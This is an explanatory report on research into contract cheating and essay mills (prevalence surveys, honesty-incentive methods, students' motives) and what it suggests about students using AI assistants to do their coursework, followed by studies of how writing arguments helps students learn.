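# What essay-mill and contract-cheating research predicts about AI-assisted learning

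## What is contract cheating, and how does AI help resemble it?

Contract cheating is when a student submits work for credit that a third party did for them. The third party may be a friend, a relative, a freelancer or an essay mill, a business that writes assignments to order. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students have also been able to get essays from an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot or agent built on a large language model. Research on contract cheating began about sixteen years earlier. It records what happened when students could already hand over their coursework if they were willing to pay, wait and trust a stranger.

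### Origin and meaning of the term

Clarke and Lancaster (2006) coined the term "contract cheating" in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?*. They studied RentACoder, a website where people posted programming jobs and freelancers bid for them. They checked the requests by hand, classed 12.3% as contract cheating, and identified 236 people who had posted them. Only 8.1% of the 236 had made a single request, while more than half had made between two and seven. Clarke and Lancaster concluded that the cheating was becoming habitual. That is plausible for the people they identified, but someone who posts seven assignments is easier to spot than someone who posts one, and a count of requests on one website doesn't measure what share of all students cheat.

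Their definition required payment, but most later ones don't. *What is contract cheating?*, from the Australian higher-education regulator TEQSA, points out that students also get assignments from friends and family, or with credits earned on file-sharing sites. Eaton and Moya's *Horizon Scanning Report on Academic and Institutional Integrity* uses an Irish definition that applies "whether or not payment or other favour is involved". The wider sense is more useful for thinking about learning, since a student learns as little from an essay written by a sister as from one written by a company. Outsourcing is a still wider category that covers having any other person or system do work the student was meant to do. A student who has an AI assistant write an essay is outsourcing it, whether or not the university counts software as a "third party".

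Contract cheating overlaps with plagiarism, and some British universities classify it as plagiarism. Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018), in *Contract cheating in UK higher education*, explain why others treat the two separately. A plagiarist copies someone's work without credit, sometimes by accident, and usually has to do some work to combine the pieces. A student who commissions an essay may do almost nothing except pay. The commissioned text is also new, so software that looks for copied passages finds little.

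The line between contract cheating and tutoring is harder to draw. Newton (2018), in *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, quotes a definition that he and a colleague had proposed a year earlier. It requires that the third party's input be "not permitted" and large enough to leave reasonable doubt about whose work the assessment represents. A tutor who explains why an argument fails meets neither condition, but one who rewrites the argument may meet one or both. Because the first condition depends on permission, the same help can be acceptable in one course and count as cheating in another.

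### How a student orders an essay

In *What grade do you get if you pay £257 for an essay?*, Daniel Sokol (2018), a barrister who represents students accused of cheating, describes each step of buying an essay under a false name. He asked for 2,000 words of first-class standard on whether doctors should always tell patients the truth, a subject on which he had written a doctorate.

Sokol began in a live chat, where an agent assured him that the service was confidential and the work free of plagiarism. When he hinted that his university would punish him if it found out, she recited the refund policy. She said a writer could finish in three hours, but he allowed two and a half days. He entered the title, length, number of references and citation style, paid 15% extra for a writer with at least a master's degree, and chose one from about a dozen profiles. The company also offered an outline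 for £30. Sokol declined it, but saw that a student under suspicion could use it as evidence of having written the essay. The bill came to £257. He could message the writer while she worked, and the writer promised that no one would tell the university.

The essay arrived two hours early, and three plagiarism checkers found nothing. Sokol gave it 58 out of 100, which is a high lower second at British universities, two classes below a first. The essay made sweeping claims, misdescribed the Hippocratic oath and cited nothing later than 2008.

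Sokol knew he was marking a bought essay, which may have made him harsher. Medway and colleagues avoided that problem by using markers who did not know where the essays had come from. Posing as a management student, they ordered 2,000-word essays on branding from three mills, paying £250, £170 and £370.50. The £170 essay never arrived. They sent the other two to ten academics who taught the subject. The average marks were 60.3 for the essay ordered as an upper second and 59.5 for the more expensive one, ordered as a first. Individual marks ranged from 40 to 75 on one and from 50 to 85 on the other. So a bought essay could pass, and most of the markers did not see better work in the more expensive one.

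Other buyers did worse. In a 2019 study by Sutherland-Smith and Dullaghan, 52% of purchased work fell short of the pass mark, according to *Dangers of contract cheating*, a guide from Coast Mountain College Library in Canada.

### Buying an essay and asking for one

The obvious difference between essay mills and AI assistants is price. The mills that Medway and colleagues studied charged more for a longer essay, a higher degree level, a better grade or a tighter deadline. An AI assistant charges nothing extra for any of these. In *What is Next for Essay Mills?* (2023), Plagiarism Today asked why a student would pay for one human-written essay when a simple prompt produces several versions for free.

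An AI assistant delivers text in seconds or minutes, while an essay mill takes hours or days, and this difference may matter as much as the difference in price. Ordering from a mill takes a decision, a card number and some planning. A student can ask an AI assistant for one paragraph, or for help fixing a sentence, without any of these, and can therefore end up outsourcing parts of an assignment they meant to write themselves.

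Essay mills lost their advantage in quality within months of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, Times Higher Education's *Essay mills 'under threat from rise of ChatGPT'* reported that students were already using chatbots to get answers as good as or better than those they might have bought. Models have improved a great deal since then.

A student who buys from an essay mill also gives the company information it can use for blackmail. In *Students that use essay mills are vulnerable to blackmail*, Sokol and Talbot describe two clients of their law practice. One tried to cancel minutes after ordering. The company threatened to inform his university, post the work online and sue him, and he paid. The other asked for a refund on a bad essay. The company said it would have to contact the head of her university, then offered to close her account quietly for £300. She paid, and was then told that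 the money had not arrived and that she should send another £300. These two cases show how the extortion works, but not how common it is. When a student uses an AI assistant, no human writer needs to know. The provider may keep a record of the conversation, but its business does not depend on threatening individual students.

Students seem to treat AI and essay mills as substitutes, up to a point. In *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues tracked visits to 44 sites and found that unpaid search traffic surged during the pandemic and declined from 2023. The timing of the decline fits both the spread of AI and the end of remote assessment, and a visit doesn't always lead to an order. In *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?*, Carrigan discusses figures in which traffic to mills had fallen, though the mills survived, while traffic to AI services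 that write for students or disguise machine-written text had jumped. Fear of detection may help keep the mills in business. The American broadcaster KQED introduces the trade through an imagined student who goes to a mill because she doesn't want to be caught using ChatGPT.

Contract cheating and AI help differ most clearly in what is permitted. Some mills call their product a "model answer" and tell customers, usually in small print, not to submit it, but few universities would accept the text as a student's own work. An AI assistant will also write the essay, which is automation use (having AI produce the work itself). But the same assistant will explain a theory, question a claim or comment on a draft while the student does the writing, which is augmentation use. Many courses allow some of that. Eaton and Moya call AI apps "a pauper's tutor" because they offer something like private tuition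 to students who can't afford it. Using a mill is nearly always against the rules, while a student working with an AI assistant may switch between permitted and prohibited uses several times in an evening.

### The two jobs of an assignment

One reason teachers set assignments is to make students learn. In *Academic Integrity in the Age of AI*, Bertram Gallant, Davis and Khan (2026) observe that ChatGPT could produce in seconds an essay that would have taken a person several hours, and that those hours "were meant to stimulate critical reading and thinking", along with analysis, summary and the reworking of ideas. On this view, the finished essay matters much less than the work of writing it.

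The other reason is to certify what the student can do. Employers, patients and the public rely on a degree without seeing the work behind it, so they depend on what researchers call assessment validity, the extent to which a grade shows what the student can do. Bertram Gallant and colleagues argue that degrees lose their meaning and value when assessments no longer validly reflect learning.

Outsourcing an assignment usually damages both learning and certification, but it can damage one without the other. A student who already knows the material and buys an essay to save a weekend loses little learning, but the grade is then evidence of someone else's ability. If a student has AI write an ungraded practice essay, no one is deceived, but the student still misses the practice. Using AI heavily with the teacher's permission is honest, but the grade may be weak evidence of what the student could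 do alone. Rules against cheating were written mainly with certification in mind, so whether they allow a use of AI is a poor guide to whether the student will learn from it.

### Six predictions

If AI assistance resembles contract cheating closely enough, research on contract cheating should help predict what happens when students use AI. The six predictions below are inferences from that research, not forecasts about AI that the researchers published.

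1. Cheaper and easier outsourcing means more of it. Medway and colleagues discuss the idea, borrowed from criminology, that people weigh the reward of an offence against its risk and effort. If students do this, near-zero cost should draw in many who would never have given a mill their card number.

2. Pressure and opportunity matter as well as character. Newton lists factors that earlier studies linked to cheating, among them stress, lack of time, studying in a second language, a poor learning environment and the belief that everyone else is doing it. AI outsourcing should then cluster around deadlines and badly run courses, and plenty of otherwise honest students should do it.

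3. Students who outsource do worse unaided. If the hours of work are what teach, a student who skips them should score lower on an unaided test, meaning one taken without AI or other help, even when the coursework grade looks fine.

4. Detection catches some cases and accuses some innocent students. Medway and colleagues ran their two bought essays through Turnitin, the text-matching software many universities use, and the scores would not have raised an alarm at their own institutions. Human judgement was no steadier: markers differed by up to 35 points on the same essay. A suspicion loose enough to catch work like this will probably fall on some honest writers too.

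5. Laws against suppliers change little. Mills can sell across borders, and Medway and colleagues doubted that anyone could regulate them effectively. The experts whom Times Higher Education consulted thought chatbots might threaten the mills far more than legislation had. A law aimed at AI assistants would face the further difficulty that most of their uses are legitimate.

6. Redesign works mainly where the student is observed. Medway and colleagues suggested supervised exams and oral questioning, among other changes, because the student has to turn up or interact with an examiner. They also doubted that universities with large classes could afford them. A more ingenious essay question, answered at home, should help much less.

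The prediction about unaided performance is especially easy to test badly. Newton's list of factors also includes low grades, so students who outsource may have been struggling before they started. A researcher who simply compared them with other students could mistake that existing gap for an effect of outsourcing. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets the AI. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the AI.

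Researchers often report that difference as an effect size, measured in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If exam marks have an SD of 10 points and the AI group averages 3 points lower, the effect size is −0.3 SD. Readers can then compare results from a 100-point exam with results from a 20-question quiz.

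## How many students hand over their work, and why?

Nobody knows exactly how many students hand in work that someone else did. Universities catch very few of them, so researchers rely mostly on surveys, and students who have bought essays have good reasons to lie or not respond. Estimates for paid contract cheating range from about 2% to about 16% of students. For cheating with AI, the best figure is at least 9% of the students who used it, but that dates from spring 2024, when far fewer students used AI than do now.

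To test the prediction that students outsource more work when it is cheaper to do so, researchers need to know how many did it before and after ChatGPT. The earlier figure is much less certain than headlines about an "epidemic" of essay mills implied.

### Surveys before ChatGPT

In *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, Newton collected every English-language survey he could find on whether students had paid someone to do an assignment. The 71 samples from 65 studies, dating from 1978 to 2016, covered 54,514 students, of whom 1,919 (3.52%) said they had. In the samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7%, which Newton scaled up to 31 million students worldwide.

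Some of that rise may be real. But the year of a survey accounted for only about 14% of the variation between samples, and admissions of other kinds of cheating rose over the same period. A bigger problem is that most of the larger studies came from North America, while the more recent ones, including those with high rates, came from elsewhere. Newton accepted that paid cheating might always have been more common outside North America. If so, part of the increase comes from comparing earlier North American students with later students in other countries.

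Three long-running studies point the other way. Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, describes them in an interview, Universitas' *Guy Curtis*. In all three, plagiarism and cheating fell between 1990 and 2019. The fall seems to have been largest for copying and pasting, which text-matching software catches, so the overall decline could hide a rise in bought essays. Still, researchers who follow the same behaviour for decades can spot a trend more reliably than someone pooling surveys designed for other purposes.

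Newton acknowledged weaknesses in his data. Across the 39 samples for which he could calculate a response rate, only 5.86% of the students who could have answered did. About 70% of the samples consisted of whoever volunteered. In more than half, the researchers did not report telling students that their answers were anonymous. Newton thought all this made the cheating figures too low, since students who had cheated would be more afraid of a survey about cheating. People who volunteer for surveys also tend to be older, female and well educated, while earlier studies had linked cheating with being young and male. He saw little value in more surveys of the same kind.

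The 3.52% is therefore probably an underestimate for its period. The 15.7% is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on where researchers happened to run surveys after 2014.

### Paying for honest answers

Detected cases understate contract cheating even more than surveys do. Curtis (2021), in *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, mentions MyMaster, an Australian cheating scandal that involved thousands of students. Those students made up less than 0.2% of the student body even at the worst-affected universities. In surveys, 2% to 4% of Australian students admitted to contract cheating, and Curtis suspected that many others had not admitted it.

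He and his colleagues therefore gave students a reason to be honest. They surveyed 4,098 students at six universities and six independent colleges, and for each one who took part, they donated money to a charity the student had chosen beforehand. They told half the students that the charity would get more if their answers were more truthful, and gave them a link explaining how they would judge truthfulness.

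It isn't obvious how anyone could. The researchers used a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which the MIT economist Drazen Prelec developed. Each student answers the question and also predicts how other students will answer it. According to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021), an answer earns a high honesty score if it turns out to be more common than students predicted, even if few people give it. In simplified form:

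score for an answer = log₂ (actual share giving it ÷ predicted share giving it)

Suppose students predict, on average, that 3% will admit to buying an essay, and 6% actually admit it. "Yes" was twice as common as predicted, so each student who said yes scores log₂ (6 ÷ 3) = 1. "No" was slightly less common than predicted, at 94% against 97%, so each student who said no scores about −0.05. The full method also rewards students whose predictions are accurate.

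This favours honesty because people use their own behaviour as a clue to everyone else's. A student who has bought an essay will usually think buying is more common than other students think it is. She should therefore expect "yes" answers to be more common than students predict on average. That gives her a reason to answer truthfully, and the same reasoning applies to "no" for a student who has never bought one. The argument depends on other people answering honestly too.

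Few of the students can have worked through the logarithms behind the incentive, but they only needed to believe that lying would cost their charity money, and apparently many did. Students in the incentive group were 2.46 times as likely to admit buying and submitting an assignment. Curtis argues that people hide bad behaviour even in anonymous surveys because they doubt the anonymity, dislike admitting the truth to themselves, or have nothing to gain from honesty. The incentive addressed the last of these reasons by tying honest answers to more money for the student's charity.

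The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain. Without the incentive, students admitted to cheating at about the same rate as in earlier surveys. If that rate was 2%, about 40 students in half the sample admitted to it, and a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio noticeably.

If 2% of students admit without an incentive that they bought work, multiplying by the experiment's 2.46 gives about 5%, but Curtis and his colleagues' final estimate was 7.9%. They combined the admissions with two kinds of guess. Students had estimated what share of cheats would admit it. If 5% admit it and students think only half of all buyers would, the implied rate is 10%. Students had also estimated directly how many of their peers cheated. Using the same kinds of data, the researchers estimated that 11.4% of students had submitted work from file-sharing sites.

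Two of the three inputs to the 7.9% estimate are students' opinions about other students, which can be very inaccurate. *Why Students Do Not Engage in Contract Cheating* (Rundle, Curtis and Clare, 2019) cites a survey in which guesses about the prevalence of contract cheating ranged from zero to over 90%. Ordinary surveys probably miss more than half of the students who buy work. The 7.9% figure is a reasonable estimate, but it involves a lot of guesswork.

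One result that matters for AI is that the incentive made little difference to how many students admitted submitting work from file-sharing sites. They had less reason to hide this than buying an essay. Curtis told Times Higher Education that students seemed to find it more acceptable and to think it was more common.

### Asking about AI without asking anyone to confess

The largest study of undergraduates' use of generative AI appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues analysed answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, reports that about two-thirds of the students used generative AI and almost 40% used it at least monthly.

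To measure cheating, the researchers used a list experiment, which estimates how many students have cheated without asking any of them to admit it individually. For example, a researcher could randomly split a class into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have a part-time job" and "I have changed my major". The other group sees the same four plus "I have used AI on an assignment when it wasn't allowed". Each student reports only how many of the statements are true, so an answer of "2" doesn't show whether the cheating statement is one of them. If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 1.89, the extra 0.09 must come from the added statement, so about 9% of the students have cheated with AI.

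This privacy makes the estimate noisier, because variation in the other items, such as part-time jobs and changed majors, gets mixed in with the answer. If students' counts have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 1,000 students give a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points, so a true rate of 9% would be hard to tell from zero. With 47,500 students in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points. A list experiment on a rare behaviour therefore needs a sample roughly as large as Chirikov's.

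The result was at least 9%, but some accounts of the study treat this as a share of all students, while Kapoor gives it as a share of students who used AI, which would be about 6% of everyone surveyed. Her version fits the other numbers more easily. The rate was 7% among monthly users and 26% among daily users. Even if people who used AI less than once a month cheated as often as monthly users, which is probably an overestimate, those using it at least monthly would need an average rate of about 18% for 9% of all students to have cheated. That would require a lot of daily users for early 2024. If the 9% refers to AI users, the same group would need an average rate of only about 10%.

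The gap between daily and monthly users is large, but Chirikov says the researchers don't know whether using AI more makes students cheat more, or whether students inclined to cheat use it more often. Both could easily be true. Cheating was also more common outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, possibly because chatbots in early 2024 were already good at essays but less reliable at technical problems. If so, the gap between disciplines may have closed since.

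Chirikov calls the estimates conservative. The list protects students who know they cheated, but it misses those who don't realise they broke a rule. Students can easily make this mistake with AI, because the rules differ between courses and a grammar checker may offer to rewrite the whole page. Chirikov also told Kapoor that the survey already feels as if it came "from a past life".

### Why the figures do not form a trend

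Almost every student now uses AI for coursework, at least in Britain. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), written for the British higher-education think tank HEPI, found that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates used AI in some form and 94% used generative AI to help with assessed work. The survey took place in December 2025, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students*. A year earlier, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share using generative AI for assessments had risen from 53% to 88%.

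Those three HEPI figures show a trend, because they come from one series about one population. But they measure AI use, most of which may be legitimate. The most common purposes in Freeman's survey were having concepts explained, getting articles summarised and finding ideas for research. The 94% includes students who asked a chatbot to explain a theory, so it isn't comparable to Newton's 3.52%, which is the share of students who paid for an essay.

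Comparing figures for AI use from different surveys can mislead. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of Middlebury College in Vermont, reports that about 39% of Middlebury students had used AI for their studies by autumn 2023, while a national American survey found 56% using it on assignments or exams. It also reports that 87.5% of Harvard undergraduates were using AI by spring 2024, when Chirikov found that about two-thirds of students at public universities were. The Harvard figure is more than double the Middlebury figure from about six months earlier, but much of the gap may come from differences between the colleges and the survey questions.

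The cheating figures are even harder to compare. Newton counted students who had ever paid for an assignment, mostly by asking them directly. Curtis used incentives and guesses to estimate how many Australians had bought one. Chirikov used a list to estimate how many American AI users had cheated with AI. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, Newton's 3.5% and 15.7%, Curtis's 7.9% and Chirikov's 9% do not form a single trend over time.

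It would help to compare similar students' answers to the same question before and after November 2022, and research close to this exists for schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites research in which middle and high school students' reports of cheating were already high before ChatGPT and stayed about the same afterwards. This counts against the simplest version of the prediction. One explanation is that students who used to copy from friends now copy from AI, so the number who cheat hasn't changed. Another is that students who let AI do part of the work don't report it as cheating. A survey can't easily separate these explanations or measure how much of their work students hand over. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also mentions a study that looked at what 70 undergraduates actually did, and identified a pattern of use in which chatbots did most of the work and the students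 contributed little or nothing.

### Why students do it

For *Contract cheating* (2018), Bretag, Harper and colleagues surveyed students at eight Australian universities in late 2016 about seven ways of sharing or outsourcing work. They received 14,086 responses, from 4.38% of enrolled students. Of these respondents, 5.78% had done at least one of the five things the researchers classed as cheating, most commonly helping someone in an exam. Only 2.2% had obtained an assignment in order to submit it, and about two-thirds of them, or about 1.5% of all respondents, handed it in.

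Very few of these students had used an essay mill. They mostly got the work from other students, friends or relatives, and paid for it in only 13% of cases. Most of them could truthfully have answered no to Newton's question, which was about payment.

Bretag and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate overlapping influences. Once the model took account of other factors, the subject students studied made no difference to cheating, even though engineering students made up a quarter of the cheating group and only 13% of respondents. Three things predicted obtaining an assignment to submit: being male, being dissatisfied with the teaching, and seeing lots of opportunities to cheat. Only 55% of the cheating group said their teachers made sure they understood what an assignment required, compared with 70% of other students. Lots of opportunities to cheat were seen by 42% of the cheating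 group and 29% of the rest.

These are correlations, and in both cases the causation could be reversed. Students who have cheated may find it comforting to blame the teaching, and students looking for opportunities to cheat will notice more of them. But unclear instructions and too little feedback could plausibly leave students stuck and needing help.

The evidence on language is mixed. Curtis found that students whose first language wasn't English were three times as likely to admit to contract cheating. In Bretag's model, speaking another language at home predicted some kinds of exam cheating but did not stand out as a predictor of obtaining an assignment. International students did not think cheating was more acceptable, so "culture" is a poor explanation, and a better one is having to write 2,000 words in a second language with little support.

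Fear of failure comes up repeatedly in this research. In *Fear of failure*, Ajit, Maikkara and Ramku (2024) gave 117 students at a British university a list of possible reasons for contract cheating. The top two were fear of failure and lack of self-confidence, each accepted as a reason by 77% of the students. Difficulty with academic English and lack of time because of part-time jobs followed at 70%. The ranking deserves little weight because the scores are close together, many participants were probably friends or acquaintances of the researchers, and all but 14 were international students. Participants were also explaining why students in general cheat, which they may not have known.

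Following students through a term to see who cheats would give better evidence, but other research points the same way. Curtis told Universitas that in a study then under review, anxiety, stress and similar emotions predicted an intention to cheat. *International Predictors of Contract Cheating in Higher Education* lists fear of failure, pressure for high grades and lack of time among the factors that studies in several countries have linked to cheating. Chirikov gives a similar account of AI cheating at selective American universities, where students feel they need perfect grades to get an internship or a place in graduate school, and the cost of a degree pushes them to finish quickly. With AI, they can have something to submit in under half an hour instead of after a night's work.

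All this supports the prediction that pressure and opportunity matter as well as character. Another study Curtis described to Universitas also shows the role of character. Students who scored higher for Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more likely to intend to cheat, partly because they expected to feel less guilty.

### Which restraints does AI remove?

Most students don't buy essays, although sellers are easy to find. Rundle and colleagues asked 1,204 students who said they had never bought one to rate 21 possible reasons for not doing so, from 1 ("not a reason at all") to 5 (the main reason). Some of the average ratings appear below, with a judgement about how each reason changes when an AI assistant supplies the work.

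| Reason for not buying work | Average rating | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong or immoral | 4.20 | Remains, where the student sees the use as cheating |
| I would only cheat myself, since I study to learn | 3.83 | Remains, where the student notices the loss |
| Being caught could harm my career | 3.37 | Remains, but depends on the risk of detection |
| I am afraid of getting caught | 3.05 | Remains, but depends on the risk of detection |
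| I don't trust others to do it well | 2.93 | Mostly gone |
| I don't trust others to do it on time | 2.34 | Gone |
| I wouldn't know where to find someone | 2.09 | Gone |
| I can't afford it | 2.00 | Gone |

AI removes the reasons for not cheating that students rated lowest and leaves the ones they rated highest. That seems reassuring. If most students avoid cheating because they think it is wrong and want to learn, a free essay shouldn't tempt them much more than an expensive one. The sample was lopsided, with 87.5% women and a fifth of the students majoring in psychology, but another study found the same reasons. Erguvan (2022), in *University students' understanding of contract cheating*, held focus groups with 25 students in Kuwait. Those who had not cheated tended to be competitive, confident and keen to learn, and students with strong moral values also avoided it.

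Students' claims that price doesn't stop them from buying essays are only partly reassuring, because people like to give flattering explanations of their own good behaviour. A student who rules out buying essays on principle also never checks the price, so she will naturally say it isn't what stops her. If her principle weakened or disappeared, the price might matter a great deal.

In an experiment that Newton describes, Rigby and colleagues gave 90 British undergraduates a series of imaginary offers to buy an essay, varying conditions such as its price, its quality, and the penalty for getting caught. Half the students were willing to buy in at least one scenario, and 7.8% were willing in all of them. Students were more willing when the essay was good and the risk of a penalty was lower. The sample was small, and accepting an imaginary offer is much easier than handing in a bought essay.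 Even so, a fairly large group of students seems willing to outsource work on the right terms, and AI offers better terms than essay mills did.

Students' moral objections to buying an essay may not fully apply to using AI. When Ajit and colleagues asked what counted as academic misconduct, 79.5% of students chose paying an outsider to do some or all of an assignment, but well under half chose getting a friend or relative to do part of a project. Students in Curtis's study seem to have felt the same way about file-sharing. Paying for help makes it feel more like cheating. AI involves no seller and often no payment, so many students who would be ashamed to buy an essay may feel little shame about letting a chatbot write two paragraphs of one.

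Some students cheat even though they believe it is wrong. In Bretag's survey, 92% of the cheating group agreed that it was wrong to obtain an assignment to submit, compared with 98% of everyone else.

Lack of opportunity got the lowest ratings in Rundle's survey as a reason for not cheating, but students with less self-control tended to give it more weight. They are also the students most likely to be behind the night before a deadline, and an AI assistant is available all night. Lack of opportunity may also have kept some online students from cheating. In Bretag's survey, students who studied entirely online made up 9.3% of respondents but only 4.3% of the cheating group. Bretag and colleagues suggest that these students didn't have the campus friends who supplied most of the outsourced work, but students can now get that work from AI instead.

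Fear of failure pushes students towards handing over their work, while fear of getting caught deters them. AI doesn't reduce the pressure to get good grades, but students who use it no longer have to rely on a stranger who might miss the deadline or threaten blackmail. The remaining risk is that a marker or a detector will catch them, and students who think that unlikely have one less reason to hold back.

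The wish to learn should survive AI better than the other restraints, because it doesn't depend on rules or on anyone finding out. But it only restrains students who can tell when they aren't learning. A student who buys an essay knows she didn't write it, but one who spends an evening with a chatbot, reads what it produces, changes some sentences and gets a good grade may feel that she has learned a lot. Chirikov warns that she can come away without the skill the assignment was meant to build. He suggests that students ask themselves whether they could do a similar task alone the next day.

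## What does writing an argument teach the writer?

A student who has someone or something else write her essay loses what she would have learned from writing it. Teachers who set essays mainly to help students understand a subject, whatever the quality of the text, are using "writing to learn". In experiments, most of them in schools, writing to learn raises test scores by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations on average. Writing an argument seems to improve a student's understanding of how facts fit together more than her memory of them. It can also teach her less than writing a summary would, especially if she knows little about the subject.

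### From question to essay

Suppose a history student has to explain why Ireland's population fell sharply between 1846 and 1850. She has tables of crop yields and rents, emigration figures, and a text about voting rights.

The writer starts by selecting evidence. Few of the sources answer her question directly, because they were written for other purposes, so she has to decide what each one is good for. This should teach her to judge relevance and, if the sources vary in quality, reliability.

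Then she relates the sources to each other. One table shows rents rising and another shows more people leaving, and she has to connect them. *Effects of Instructional Conditions on Comprehension from Multiple Sources* (Wiley, Jaeger and Griffin, 2018), a review of experiments on learning from several texts, treats making such connections as the key to understanding. A student can absorb a single textbook chapter fairly passively, by remembering it as its author arranged it, but with several sources she has to build the account herself.

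Taking a position makes her test that account. *Learning About Plate Tectonics Through Argument-Writing* (Klein and Samuels, 2010) breaks this process into small steps. The writer knows that an argument needs evidence, so she picks a fact from a source and considers whether it supports her claim. If it does, she has made a new connection, and if not, she may change the claim. The history student might begin by blaming the potato blight, then read that the same blight struck Belgium and the Netherlands, where far fewer people died. She now needs a better claim, perhaps that the blight killed so many in Ireland because millions of poor tenants had little else to eat.

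A sceptic could object that the blight simply destroyed more of the crop in Ireland. To answer, the writer has to compare the harvests, and she may find that the sceptic is partly right. Answering objections should therefore teach her how much her evidence can support. If she revises the argument and not just the punctuation, she may also notice that a step that seemed obvious to her is missing from the page, and filling the gap can send her back to the sources.

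Klein and Samuels tested part of this theory on 60 Canadian pupils in grades 7 and 8. Two classes had lessons in writing arguments and a third didn't, and all three later wrote about whether the continents move. Pupils tended to learn more science from the task if they made more argumentative moves, such as giving evidence or answering a rebuttal, and used more facts from the sources. Longer and more coherent essays were also associated with more learning. But able pupils probably write better essays and learn more anyway, so the moves themselves may not have caused the learning.

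### Telling and transforming

A student can also answer the question without doing most of this. In the 1980s, the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia described two ways of writing an essay, after studying several hundred transcripts of writers thinking aloud.

They called the first "knowledge telling." The words "Ireland" and "1846" remind the student of the blight, so she writes that the potato crop failed. That sentence reminds her that people starved, and writing that down reminds her that many sailed to America. She stops when nothing else comes to mind. The essay may be accurate and may well pass, but she has only written down what she already knew, and she understands it little better than before.

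In knowledge transforming, she works out what to believe about the famine while also working out how to convince a reader, and each problem affects the other. Say she wants to blame the British government, and realises that a sceptical reader will ask what it could have done. To persuade that reader, she has to find out about food exports and relief schemes. What she finds may change her own view, and then she has to make a different case.

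Bereiter and Scardamalia worried that schools encourage "inert" knowledge, which students can state but can't easily use for anything else. Their account of knowledge telling describes inexperienced writers fairly well, but there is less evidence for their account of knowledge transforming. The distinction still matters for outsourcing, because a student who would only have told what she knew loses some practice at remembering it, while one who would have transformed it also loses most of the thinking. The teacher can't be sure which the student would have done.

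### How much students learn by writing

*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 56 experiments on pupils in grades 1 to 12, roughly ages 6 to 18. Pupils who wrote about the material scored 0.30 SD higher on average than pupils who wrote less about it or not at all. Extra teaching doesn't explain the gain, because the meta-analysis excluded studies in which the two groups had different amounts of teaching time or covered different content. But 18% of the studies found a negative effect, as Wexler points out in *The Writing Effect*.

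The pooled studies range from brief notes to full arguments. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a German review of the meta-analysis, lists the results by type of task. Argumentative writing had an average effect of 0.42 SD, compared with 0.34 for informational writing and 0.33 for journals. But only seven experiments used arguments, and their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.67. Graham and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of writing. *Science Writing Interventions and Student Achievement*, a smaller meta-analysis of ten experiments on school science presented as a poster in April 2026, ranked explanatory writing ahead of argument. These averages therefore give little reason to think that writing an argument teaches more than other kinds of writing.

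The 0.30 may also be a bit high. The average gain was 0.21 SD in the 31 experiments that used random assignment, compared with 0.42 in the 25 that didn't. That difference could be due to chance, and Graham and colleagues found no reliable link between a study's quality and its result. Still, randomised experiments are more trustworthy, so 0.2 is the safer guess.

It is also close to an earlier estimate. *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) found a small gain across 48 school and college programmes. *Allowing τ² to Differ Across Subgroups*, a worked example for the metafor statistics package, recalculates that gain from the same data as 0.22 SD. Longer programmes worked better, as did those that prompted students to think about their own understanding, for example by asking what still confused them.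 The 2020 meta-analysis also found a larger gain with such prompts (0.40 SD, against 0.15 without), though that difference was not statistically reliable either.

Bangert-Drowns and colleagues also found that students gained less when the individual assignments were longer, perhaps because much of the extra time goes into producing sentences. This suggests that a 3,000-word essay doesn't necessarily teach more than a one-page answer.

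### Changing one word in the task

To find out what arguing adds, researchers have to vary the type of writing while keeping the facts the same. Wiley and Voss (1999) did this in *Constructing Arguments from Multiple Sources*, as Eldridge (2014) describes in *For Understanding, Some Writing Tasks Are Better than Others*. Students took the role of a historian and wrote about what had changed Ireland's population between 1846 and 1850. Their instructions were identical except that a quarter of them were asked for a "narrative", and the rest for a "summary", an "explanation" or an "argument". Half of each group read a textbook chapter, while the other half read the same information as separate sources on a website.

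Wiley and Voss classed a sentence as "borrowed" if the student had copied or paraphrased it from the reading. They classed it as "transformed" if it joined two pieces of information from the reading, or joined one to a new claim or fact. Students who wrote arguments borrowed less, transformed more and made more causal connections. The same was true of students who read separate sources, compared with those who read the chapter.

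Afterwards the students took tests, which Wiley (2001) describes in *Supporting Understanding Through Task and Browser Design*. In one, they had to recognise conclusions that follow only from combining two sources, such as "As rent costs increased, emigration from Ireland increased." In another, they rated how similar the causes of various events were to the causes of Ireland's population loss. The important item was the poll tax in the American South after the Civil War. It caused no mass deaths, but Wiley and Voss saw the same political inequality and class conflict behind it.

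Students who had read separate sources and written arguments showed the best understanding, and according to Eldridge they were the only ones who consistently identified the underlying causes. Students who had read the textbook chapter and written narratives or summaries scored best on recognising information as the reading had presented it. A teacher who gave only a factual quiz would therefore have concluded that writing arguments was the worse exercise. Wiley says that students without a task that made them combine the website's separate sources learned less from the website than from the textbook.

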